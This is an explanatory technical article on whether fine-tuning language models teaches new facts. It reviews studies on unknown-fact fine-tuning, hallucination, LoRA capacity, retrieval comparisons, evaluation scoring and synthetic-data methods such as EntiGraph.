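# Does fine-tuning on a specialised domain teach a language model new facts, and what does it cost in other knowledge?

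## What fine-tuning changes in a language model, and how its effects on facts are measured

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by choosing tokens one after another. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first set these by pretraining the model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Organisations fine-tune models to get a certain tone or output format, or to teach them facts they lack. Researchers disagree about how well fine-tuning teaches facts and how much it damages the model's other knowledge.

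### How facts enter the weights, and which ones are missing

During pretraining the model reads a text, and at each position the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next. It then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $x_t$ based on all the tokens before it. The words "Dante was born in" tend to precede "Florence", and a model can give "Florence" a high probability there only if its weights link the two names. Lowering the loss therefore stores this link, even though the formula doesn't refer to facts.

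Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this in small models trained on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other attributes. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. For a long stretch they then predicted no better than those statistics alone would allow, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. After it, the models began to link attributes to individual names. The mechanism for recalling facts formed during the plateau. In this mechanism, early attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, combine the parts of a name. Feed-forward layers then act much like a lookup table, with the name as the key, and a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. The test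 sentences used wordings that the models had not seen for that person, so a model could not score well just by memorising sentences.

The speed of that last phase depends on how often the least frequent people appear, and some people and facts appear in real text far more often than others. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten such documents existed and more than 55% when ten thousand did. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on the questions that had lost many documents. Later models do better,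 but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still describe most knowledge in web-scale text as appearing infrequently, and survey the ways in which models lose or distort it.

Recent and private facts are a simpler case, because the pretraining text does not contain them. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, give events after a model's training cutoff and a firm's internal details as the typical things people try to teach. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* advertises a service for organisations that want a model to learn their proprietary knowledge, and its examples include manufacturing processes and industry regulations. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, by contrast, presents the method mainly as a way to get a "desired style and content", and the company has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

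### Kinds of fine-tuning

Two choices matter most for facts: what the training text looks like, and which weights the training may change.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give, here usually questions and answers. The loss has the same form as in pretraining but counts only the answer tokens. Continued pretraining keeps the original loss and applies it to every token of running text, such as articles or manuals. According to *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), question-answer pairs give the model practice in the format users will ask in but cover only the facts someone wrote a question about, whereas training on documents covers everything in them but gives no practice in answering. Many projects therefore use both methods, one after the other, or have another language model convert the documents into questions,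 summaries and rewritten versions (synthetic data).

Fine-tuning datasets also differ in size. Zhao and colleagues studied datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which they describe as the most common use. They expect different behaviour from runs large enough to resemble a second pretraining, so a result from one scale may not hold at the other.

As for the weights, full fine-tuning lets all of them change. The usual cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

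$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

and only $A$ and $B$ learn. Their shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in OpenAI's GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. With $r = 4$, $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards restores it. On GPT-3 this cut the file that each fine-tuned version needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

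Hu and colleagues designed LoRA for adapting models to tasks, and it trains so few parameters that they might not hold many facts. Back, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) with invented phone books and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", using ranks from 2 to 1,024 on two models of about 8 billion parameters. The added matrices stored the entries, but at a fixed rank accuracy fell as the list grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks. So a LoRA run that fails to teach 4,000 facts might succeed with 200, or with a higher rank.

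### Retrieval and replay

An organisation can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software searches a document collection for each question and puts the best passages into the prompt. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a typical setup. The researchers cut Wikipedia text about 2024 into overlapping chunks and converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each question, they fetched the 20 chunks with the closest vectors, re-ranked them with a second model, and placed the top four before the question. Three models with earlier training cutoffs scored 28% to 33% on four-option questions about events in 2024 without the passages, and 65% to 75% with them.

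Kou and colleagues call retrieval the standard engineering answer for questions about a document collection. But searching delays each answer, the retrieved passages lengthen the prompt, and privacy rules may forbid retrieval altogether. A fixed number of short passages can also miss evidence scattered across a long document. Fine-tuning for facts is attractive when these drawbacks matter. Closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights with no passages supplied, test whether training put a fact there.

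Replay is a precaution in which developers mix general text, or examples from earlier training, into the fine-tuning data so that the model keeps training on what it could already do. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting when developers adapt models to a domain. AWS warns that continued pretraining on proprietary data alone often causes "catastrophic forgetting", though it sells the general data that customers would mix in.

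Replay requires extra computation. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training steps goes to replay, covering the same amount of new material takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so half replay doubles the training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that the benefits can offset this extra computation. In small models, the right amount of general text improved predictions on the target material as much as having up to 1.87 times more of that material would have. They measured how well models predicted mathematics, code and instruction-following text, which is quite different from recalling a company's facts. They also observe that developers rarely use replay in supervised fine-tuning because few expect it to help with the target.

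### Three measures, and an invented drug

The effects of fine-tuning on facts come down to three quantities. Each is a difference in accuracy on some set of questions $Q$, in percentage points:

$$\Delta(Q) = \text{accuracy after fine-tuning} - \text{accuracy before}$$

For targeted recall, $Q$ consists of direct questions about the facts in the training data. For transfer, $Q$ consists of questions that require those facts but that the model did not train on. For forgetting, $Q$ consists of questions or tasks unrelated to the new material, and a negative difference indicates loss.

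Suppose a drug company fine-tunes a model on its catalogue, which states that the protein transthyretin carries the drug zelmarin (made up for this example) in the blood. Transthyretin is a real protein, and the model could have learned in pretraining that the liver makes most of the blood's supply.

| Question | Correct answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which protein carries zelmarin in the blood? | Transthyretin | Targeted recall |
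| A patient has just taken zelmarin. What transports it through the bloodstream? | Transthyretin | Transfer (rewording) |
| Which of the company's drugs does transthyretin carry? | Zelmarin | Transfer (reversal) |
| Which organ makes most of the blood protein that carries zelmarin? | The liver | Transfer (two steps) |
| What is the capital of Mongolia? | Ulaanbaatar | Forgetting |

Researchers build real tests in the same way. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned models on 150 invented facts, including that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Because the names are invented, the model cannot have been trained on these facts before. With real facts, an apparent gain may come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

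A model's score on the two-step question must be compared with its score before training. The liver makes most blood proteins, so a model could answer "the liver" about a drug it has never encountered, and only an improvement on the earlier score can count as transfer. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the new fact but be unable to do the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when its prompt contained the needed information.

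Now invent some scores, for 400 questions of each kind. Accuracy on direct questions rises from 2% to 62%, on two-step questions from 30% to 35%, and on unrelated questions it falls from 80% to 70%. Targeted recall is up 60 points, two-step transfer is up 5, and forgetting shows as a change of −10. (With 400 questions, sampling error alone can shift a score near 30% by two or three points, so even the 5 is doubtful.)

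Whether this model has improved depends on what people ask it. If the company's staff ask it 1,000 questions, of which 500 are direct, 100 need two steps and 400 are unrelated, they get about 265 more right answers than before. If the mix is 100 direct, 100 two-step and 800 unrelated, they get 15 fewer. A test of only direct questions would suggest that fine-tuning teaches facts very well, a test of only two-step questions would suggest that it hardly works, and a general exam would show only the damage. The average of the three changes, about 18 points, doesn't describe any of these situations. The figures also don't include training time, and models tend to learn wholly new facts slowly.

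### Two ways of scoring a test

The same model can also get different scores on the same facts, depending on how the tester reads off its answers.

One way to test whether a model knows a fact is to have it write an answer, which is then graded. Kandpal and colleagues accepted only text that matched a listed answer exactly. This check is easy to run but strict, since a full sentence containing the right name fails. Most recent studies use a second language model as the grader. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a grader given the reference answer agrees with human graders about as well as they agree with one another. Graders still differ on borderline cases. Kou and colleagues gave each answer to two graders and used a third when the scores differed, which happened for about 30% of roughly 242,000 answers. The first two graders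 agreed 85% of the time on the simpler question of whether an answer was acceptable at all.

The other way skips writing altogether. The tester supplies a list of options, computes the probability the model gives to each, and counts the highest as its answer. Testers set this up in several ways, including two that *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes. The prompt can list the options with letters, in which case the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D decide, and a model that handles the multiple-choice format badly will do badly whatever facts it holds. Or the tester can score the full text of each option as a continuation of the question:

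$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log p(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

where $x$ is the question and $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th token of option $i$. Every extra token lowers this sum, so long answers lose to short ones unless the tester corrects for length. If each token contributes −0.5, a two-token answer scores −1 and a six-token answer −3. Dividing by the number of tokens makes them equal.

Option-probability scoring is quick, needs no grader, and works on models that have never learned to follow instructions. It is also an easier test than asking the question without options. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, which accounts for most of the 28% to 33% that Yang and colleagues' models scored on events they could not have read about. In the drug example, a model could get full marks by giving transthyretin 34% and the other three listed proteins 30%, 20% and 16%. Without the list, the same model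 might name a fifth protein to which it assigns a higher probability than any of the four.

A model can learn to recognise a fact before it can produce it. Davidson and colleagues asked their models to state each invented fact and to judge whether a proposed answer was right. During training, the judgements became reliable first, and for a while the models could confirm, well above chance, answers that they almost never produced. A multiple-choice test may therefore detect learning that a user asking an open-ended question would not yet notice.

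The scoring method also affects how large a loss appears. For this reason, *InstructReplay* (2026), which reports a fall of 4.56 points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, checks that the model still assigned nearly all of its probability to the four option letters.

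## The view that fine-tuning brings out knowledge but adds little

According to this view, a language model learns nearly all its facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express them. Pretraining text seldom takes the form of a question followed by a short answer, so a newly pretrained model can have a fact in its weights but state it only sometimes, or only when asked in certain ways. Such facts are called latent knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions with answers can teach the model to state them more reliably. But those examples are a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, and they usually give each new fact in a single wording, so the model has little to learn it from. A rise in accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore more likely to come from latent knowledge than from new facts.

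The best-known experimental support for this view comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, who built on two earlier ideas. Zhou and colleagues (2023) produced a competent assistant by fine-tuning on only 1,000 good examples, and suggested that models learn almost everything in pretraining and little more than a style of answering afterwards. Others, including John Schulman, conjectured that fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks would train it to make things up, because it would learn to give answers for which it had no basis. If both ideas are right, developers should keep unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did something like this with Llama 3.

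### Sorting facts by what the model already knew

To test the conjecture, the researchers first had to find out which facts a model lacked. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and questions generated from Wikidata, a public database. The questions covered 12 relations, such as where a person was born, whom they married and which label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind. They collected 17 answers per prompt, or 170 per question. One was greedy, meaning the model picked the most probable token at every step, and 16 were sampled, meaning it picked tokens partly at random. They named this method SliCK.

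| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

For example, the capital of Toledo District is a MaybeKnown fact. The model's greedy answer was Punta Gorda, which is correct, with some prompts and Belmopan with others.

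The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size, with the share of Unknown facts ranging from none to all. They trained the whole model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its performance at early stopping, when it did best on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 epochs.

The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so a change in the test score reflects a change in how well the model used knowledge it already had. Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a fine-tuned model's wrong answer to a question it could answer before. The common definition is broader and covers any generated claim that contradicts real-world facts, whatever the model knew before.

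### Slow learning, then damage

At early stopping, the model had learned most of the known examples in its training set but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Retraining without the Unknown examples gave almost the same test accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, however, models trained on the full sets scored well below models trained on the same sets without the Unknown examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Long training alone can't explain this, since accuracy barely changed between early stopping and epoch 50 when every training fact was known.

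The researchers fitted a linear regression to the results after each epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, it gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, once the model has learned only the known half. Once the model has learned everything, the formula subtracts 4.15 points, leaving about 36.4%. Measured accuracy on such a dataset was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula is a little over two points too low at both points, but it predicts the size of the fall almost exactly.

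The damage also extended to questions about seven relations absent from the training data, such as who founded a company. The two coefficients for these questions were 3.2 and −3.0.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time. Each cell below gives test accuracy at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test facts | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts |
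|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |

The model trained only on Unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions about HighlyKnown facts, the ones it had known best, at early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Researchers disagree about why training on other facts reduces accuracy on these. The results for MaybeKnown, or half-known, facts are the best evidence that fine-tuning brings out knowledge. Training on half-known facts raised accuracy on other half-known facts to 69.9%, about ten points higher than training on well-known facts did. None of the tested facts were in the training data, so the extra correct answers must have come from what the model already knew.

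One remedy was to keep the Unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When half the dataset was Unknown, the model then correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, both at early stopping and at epoch 50. But at early stopping it attempted only 58.7% of questions, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, against 43% without the change.

### How training can teach a model to ignore a name

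Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proposed a mechanism for this kind of harm. A model asked "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" can use the name to recall what it read about Wallock, or it can disregard the name and offer a common occupation, such as actor. If pretraining stored the fact well, the name is the better guide, and fine-tuning on the question makes the model rely more on names. If pretraining stored it badly, the name is little help, and the model can lower its loss more easily by relying on the word "occupation". It then also relies on that word when asked about people it does know about.

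They proved this for a transformer with a single attention layer, in which a matrix $W_V$ stores facts and a matrix $W_{KQ}$ sets how much attention each token receives. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and answer $a$, they define its salience as

$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ gives the vector for a token. Salience measures how strongly the name by itself points to the right answer, and it tends to grow as the fact appears more often in pretraining. When the model trains on a question about that fact, $W_{KQ}$ changes in proportion to

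$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\left(\phi(s)\phi(p)^\top - \phi(p)\phi(p)^\top\right)$$

where $p$ is the token that asks for the relation ("occupation" in the example). The quantities $s_{\text{rel}}$ and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measure how much the name and $p$ would each help to correct the model's current prediction. If the name helps more, attention moves from $p$ to the name. If $p$ helps more, the first bracket is negative and attention moves the other way. Since $p$ occurs in every question about occupations, the model then pays less attention to the name in all of them.

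The model gives a wrong answer once the share of attention on the name falls to $d/S$ or below, where $S$ is the fact's salience and $d$ is a constant. If $d$ were 0.2, the model would answer wrongly at a share of 10% for a fact with a salience of 2, and at 50% for a fact with a salience of 0.4. The fact stays in $W_V$ throughout, but the model loses access to it.

A one-layer model is much simpler than the models people use, so they also tested the idea on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into a half about popular subjects and a half about obscure ones. The test used questions with other answers, so a model that had merely learned to output "actor" would fail. Accuracy was 20.1% before fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training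 on the obscure half. The model trained on the popular half also attended more to names, as the theory predicts.

Fine-tuning on even the obscure half raised accuracy by 17 points on facts that half did not contain, which is hard to explain unless fine-tuning brings out existing knowledge. The warning about unfamiliar facts also applies to rare facts the model has already seen. In a simulation, Ghosal and colleagues made sure that every fine-tuning fact had been in the pretraining data, and fine-tuning on the rarer facts still produced worse models. The WeaklyKnown row in the table above supports this.

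### Fine-tuning against retrieval

If fine-tuning adds few facts, it should do much worse than putting the same facts in the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared the two methods on three models with 7 billion parameters. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues, they continued pretraining the models on Wikipedia text and scored them by the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice options.

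The test of facts that the models had probably met before used five subjects from the MMLU exam, including anatomy and astronomy. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model, subject and prompt style, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 1.5 points and retrieval raised it by about 6 points. Retrieval did better in 28 of the 30 combinations, though its scores are somewhat inflated because they use whichever number of retrieved passages worked best in each case.

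To test whether the models learned new facts, they wrote 910 questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training cutoffs. They fine-tuned each model once on the original articles and once on a version with ten paraphrases of each passage.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on originals | Fine-tuned with paraphrases | Retrieval, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
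| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the originals added a few points for two models but made the third, Llama 2, worse than random guessing, which would score 25%. A model that only failed to learn should stay near its earlier score, so something else probably went wrong with Llama 2. The fine-tuned copy was also bad at using retrieved passages, scoring 32.6% with them. Paraphrases helped all three models, and accuracy rose each time more were added.

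Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, studied rare subjects, which is closer to what many organisations need. They had a language model write questions and answers from the Wikipedia summaries of the subjects in their test questions, then fine-tuned twelve models on them with a form of LoRA. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average. Mistral 7B gained the most, from 21.5% to 30.7%, and Llama 3 8B gained almost nothing. Placing the right summary in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised accuracy by 57 points on average.

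That last figure assumes a perfect search. With a real retriever, Mistral answered 60% of the questions correctly instead of 80%, still twice its score after fine-tuning. The comparison is also less fair because the generated questions may not have covered everything in the summaries, so some of the wrong answers may concern facts that were never in the training set.

Soudani and colleagues also found a drawback of full fine-tuning that a closed-book test would miss. On closed-book PopQA questions, StableLM2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 25.7% after full fine-tuning and 21.8% after LoRA. When the prompt included the right summary, the fully fine-tuned model scored 32.5% and the LoRA version scored 82.1%.

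### What later studies have found

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, because sorting the facts took more than 15 million model runs. *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) has since repeated the central comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, training one copy of each model on known facts and another on unknown facts from the same family of questions. At early stopping, the Llama copy trained on known facts scored 40.3% and the copy trained on unknown facts scored 28.3%. The gap for Mistral was about 15 points. Unknown facts therefore did more harm early in training than with PaLM 2-S, where the models trained on HighlyKnown and on Unknown facts were only three points apart at that stage.

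Gong and colleagues then put a few solved examples into the test prompts. The two Llama scores rose to 43.5% and 41.6%, closing most of the gap between them. They reported results for the prompts that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, which makes the recovery look somewhat larger. Still, a few examples in a prompt can't supply thousands of missing facts, so much of what that model seemed to have lost must still have been in its weights.

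Models also have more latent knowledge than SliCK detects. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted the facts of two newer models in the same way, fine-tuned the models on only the MaybeKnown facts, and sorted the facts again. Of the facts first labelled Unknown, Qwen2 7B could now state 3.4% at least some of the time with greedy decoding, and Llama 3 8B could state 8.3%. None of these facts had been in the training data. Sorting the facts twice without training in between showed that some of the change is chance, but the researchers attribute a significant part to fine-tuning. They suggest that the models inferred the facts from others they had learned. A simpler possibility is that the models already knew the facts and the first sorting missed them. If a model states a fact once in a thousand independent attempts, 170 attempts will miss it about 84% of the time.

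*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed recent version of this view. It used 3,468 ordinary requests to an assistant, with answers written by volunteers, whereas the 2024 studies used short questions. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions for each claim that required factual knowledge. They asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, each question twice. They counted a claim as known if the model gave a correct answer to at least two of the questions and a contradictory answer to no more than two. About 79% of these claims counted as known. Another model then rewrote the answers to leave out the claims that didn't, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

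They fine-tuned the base model on the original answers and on the rewritten ones, and asked both versions for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, while refusals rose from 4 to 252. There were fewer errors, but the number of supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern less strongly. Qwen's average score on coding, mathematics and other general tests dropped by only 0.9 points.

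Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the number of refusals fixed. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% when half the training claims were unknown and 39.1% when all of them were. The mixed dataset therefore did about as much harm as the entirely unknown one, whereas in the 2024 regression each additional Unknown fact did about the same harm. The datasets still differed in one respect, as answers in the all-known version contained more claims on average. The results support the warning about training on unfamiliar claims, but they have little bearing on whether fine-tuning can add facts, because the researchers did not check whether the models had learned any of those claims.

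### Does slow learning mean that facts cannot be added?

The conclusion that fine-tuning adds little is based mostly on how slowly PaLM 2-S learned Unknown facts. But after 50 epochs it answered every training question correctly, even when the whole dataset was Unknown, so its recall of those facts in their original wording rose from 0% to 100%. Gekhman and colleagues didn't ask about the same facts in other words, so the model may have learned only to match each question with its answer. Their test set also couldn't show whether the model could use the new facts, because they had deliberately kept those facts out of it.

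Early stopping is a poor test of learning for a similar reason. It ends training when the model does best on facts outside the training set, which happened before the model had learned most of the Unknown facts. Someone who wants to protect old knowledge should stop then, but for someone fine-tuning a model on a product catalogue, that would be before the model had learned most of the products.

The comparison with pretraining is also uneven. By early stopping, the model had been trained on each new fact five to ten times, always in the same words. The facts it could already recall well had probably appeared in many documents, in many different wordings. Pretraining does not teach rare facts reliably either, as Kandpal and colleagues found with BLOOM-176B. The models and tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the slow learning may have more to do with the number and variety of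 repetitions than with fine-tuning itself. Ovadia and colleagues' results also suggest this, since Mistral's gain on the same events rose from about 2 points to about 11 when the training text included ten rewordings of each passage.

Supporters of the view can accept much of this. Becker and colleagues object to using supervised fine-tuning to add knowledge, where datasets are small and usually state a fact once. They recommend continued pretraining or retrieval instead. Gekhman and colleagues left continued pretraining and LoRA for others to test.

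## The view that fine-tuning adds facts when the training data restate them often enough

According to this view, fine-tuning can add facts, and earlier attempts mostly failed because the training data stated each fact in too few ways. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with mathematics. A model learns linear algebra from textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and program code, which all present the same ideas differently. A new area of mathematics might have only a few textbooks, and a company's internal documents may state each fact only once. Yang, Band and colleagues think a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, so they propose having a language model write them before training starts.

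The two views differ on how much restating facts can help. Ovadia and colleagues used ten paraphrases of each passage and found a modest gain, but later experiments used hundreds of times as much text as the original documents contained.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot state

The idea goes back to Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, who trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, a dataset that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. Each biography gave six attributes, one per sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models could answer the test questions only by extracting facts from those people's biographies, which were in the original training data.

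| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but failed on most questions. Repeating the same text didn't solve this, since a larger model still failed after 1,350 passes through it.

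To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer only 2% of the time until the word before the employer's name, when its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to the details that came before it, as if everyone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT must work at Meta. A question gives only the person's name, which isn't enough for the model to recall the employer. The model got 33% of birth dates right, which fits this explanation because they always came straight after the name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly every attribute as soon as the name had appeared.

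These results concern pretraining, and Allen-Zhu and Li warn that fine-tuning is often too late to repair facts that a model has stored badly. Training on questions did not repair them in their experiments. Supporters of the view apply the results to continued pretraining, which trains a model on new text in much the same way as pretraining. Large models may need less variety than these small ones did, because their training data already describe many people in many different ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for people with a single biography.

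Questions also helped more when they came early in training. A model trained from the start on one biography per person, together with questions about some of those people, correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others.

### Why articles taught Gemini so little

Zhao and colleagues looked for similar explanations in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model. They fine-tuned it for 40 passes over 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its training cutoff. The model then correctly answered 11% of exam questions, one of which asked for the heat index in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024.

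They also fine-tuned copies of the model to reply in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and melancholic. A separate model matched the replies to the tones with 96.3% accuracy. Matching ten replies to ten tones is much easier than recalling an exact temperature, and there is far less to learn in a tone than in hundreds of facts. The gap between 11% and 96% therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning suits style but not facts.

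To separate the possible causes, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 models and ran six kinds of test on each. They varied the number of facts, the type of fact, the format of the training text, and whether the facts concerned real things, invented things or a character for the model to play. They used about 10,000 characters of training text for each fact, whatever the format.

Question-answer pairs were the best or nearly the best training format on every test except reasoning problems. Models trained on them did better at filling in blanks in Wikipedia-style articles than models trained on such articles. Numerical facts were harder to learn than categorical ones, such as which fossils occur together, and the difference was largest after training on articles. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact number. One model answered that 912 people had donated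 to a campaign when the correct figure was 578.

Results were similar for real subjects, invented subjects and facts about a character. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so part of this fall may be due to LoRA's limited capacity, which Back and colleagues measured in their phone-book experiments.

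The 259 articles were thus hard to learn from because they presented many facts, often numerical, in the least effective format. But restating a fact often is not enough if every statement of it appears within a long article. In the larger experiment, articles taught less than question-answer pairs, even though both gave each fact the same amount of text.

### How to restate a document

Researchers use a language model, called the generator, to write the extra text. They usually give it the source document each time so that it can use the document's facts instead of making up its own.

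The invented drug catalogue states that transthyretin carries zelmarin in the blood. Another page might say that a second drug, brolutin, blocks transthyretin.

*Rephrasing* is the simplest method. The generator rewrites the document many times with some randomness in its choice of words, so each version presents the same content in new wording. One version might include the sentence "Zelmarin travels through the bloodstream attached to transthyretin."

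*EntiGraph*, which Yang, Band and colleagues introduced, works in two steps:

1. The generator reads the document and lists its important people, places, objects and concepts, which the researchers call entities.
2. The generator receives the document again with two or three of these entities, and writes about how they are related in it. The researchers repeat this for many pairs and triples.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the method can produce many different texts. For brolutin and zelmarin, the generator could write that a patient taking both may have too little free transthyretin to carry the zelmarin, which can be inferred from the catalogue but is not stated there.

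*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the generator chooses how to vary the text. Given a document, the generator first suggests strategies for learning that particular text, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to something familiar or writing quiz questions. It then applies each strategy separately, and the results become training text. In one version, the prompt also describes the test that the trained model will take, and the generator comes up with possible test questions before it suggests strategies.

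### What EntiGraph and Active Reading achieved

Yang, Band and colleagues tested EntiGraph on QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books with 4,609 four-option questions. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million, about 350 times as many, and continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the result. Accuracy on closed-book questions rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model with retrieval scored 60.4%, so training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval. The trained model with retrieval scored 62.6%.

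Training on the original text alone made the model worse. As the amount of text grew, rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens.

The gain might have come from GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge of the books, since it was much stronger than the model being trained. Yang checked this in a later thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), by generating the text with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 Turbo at every amount of text but grew at the same rate. At 334 million tokens, the trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo's closed-book score of 51.3%, which is hard to explain as copying from a stronger model.

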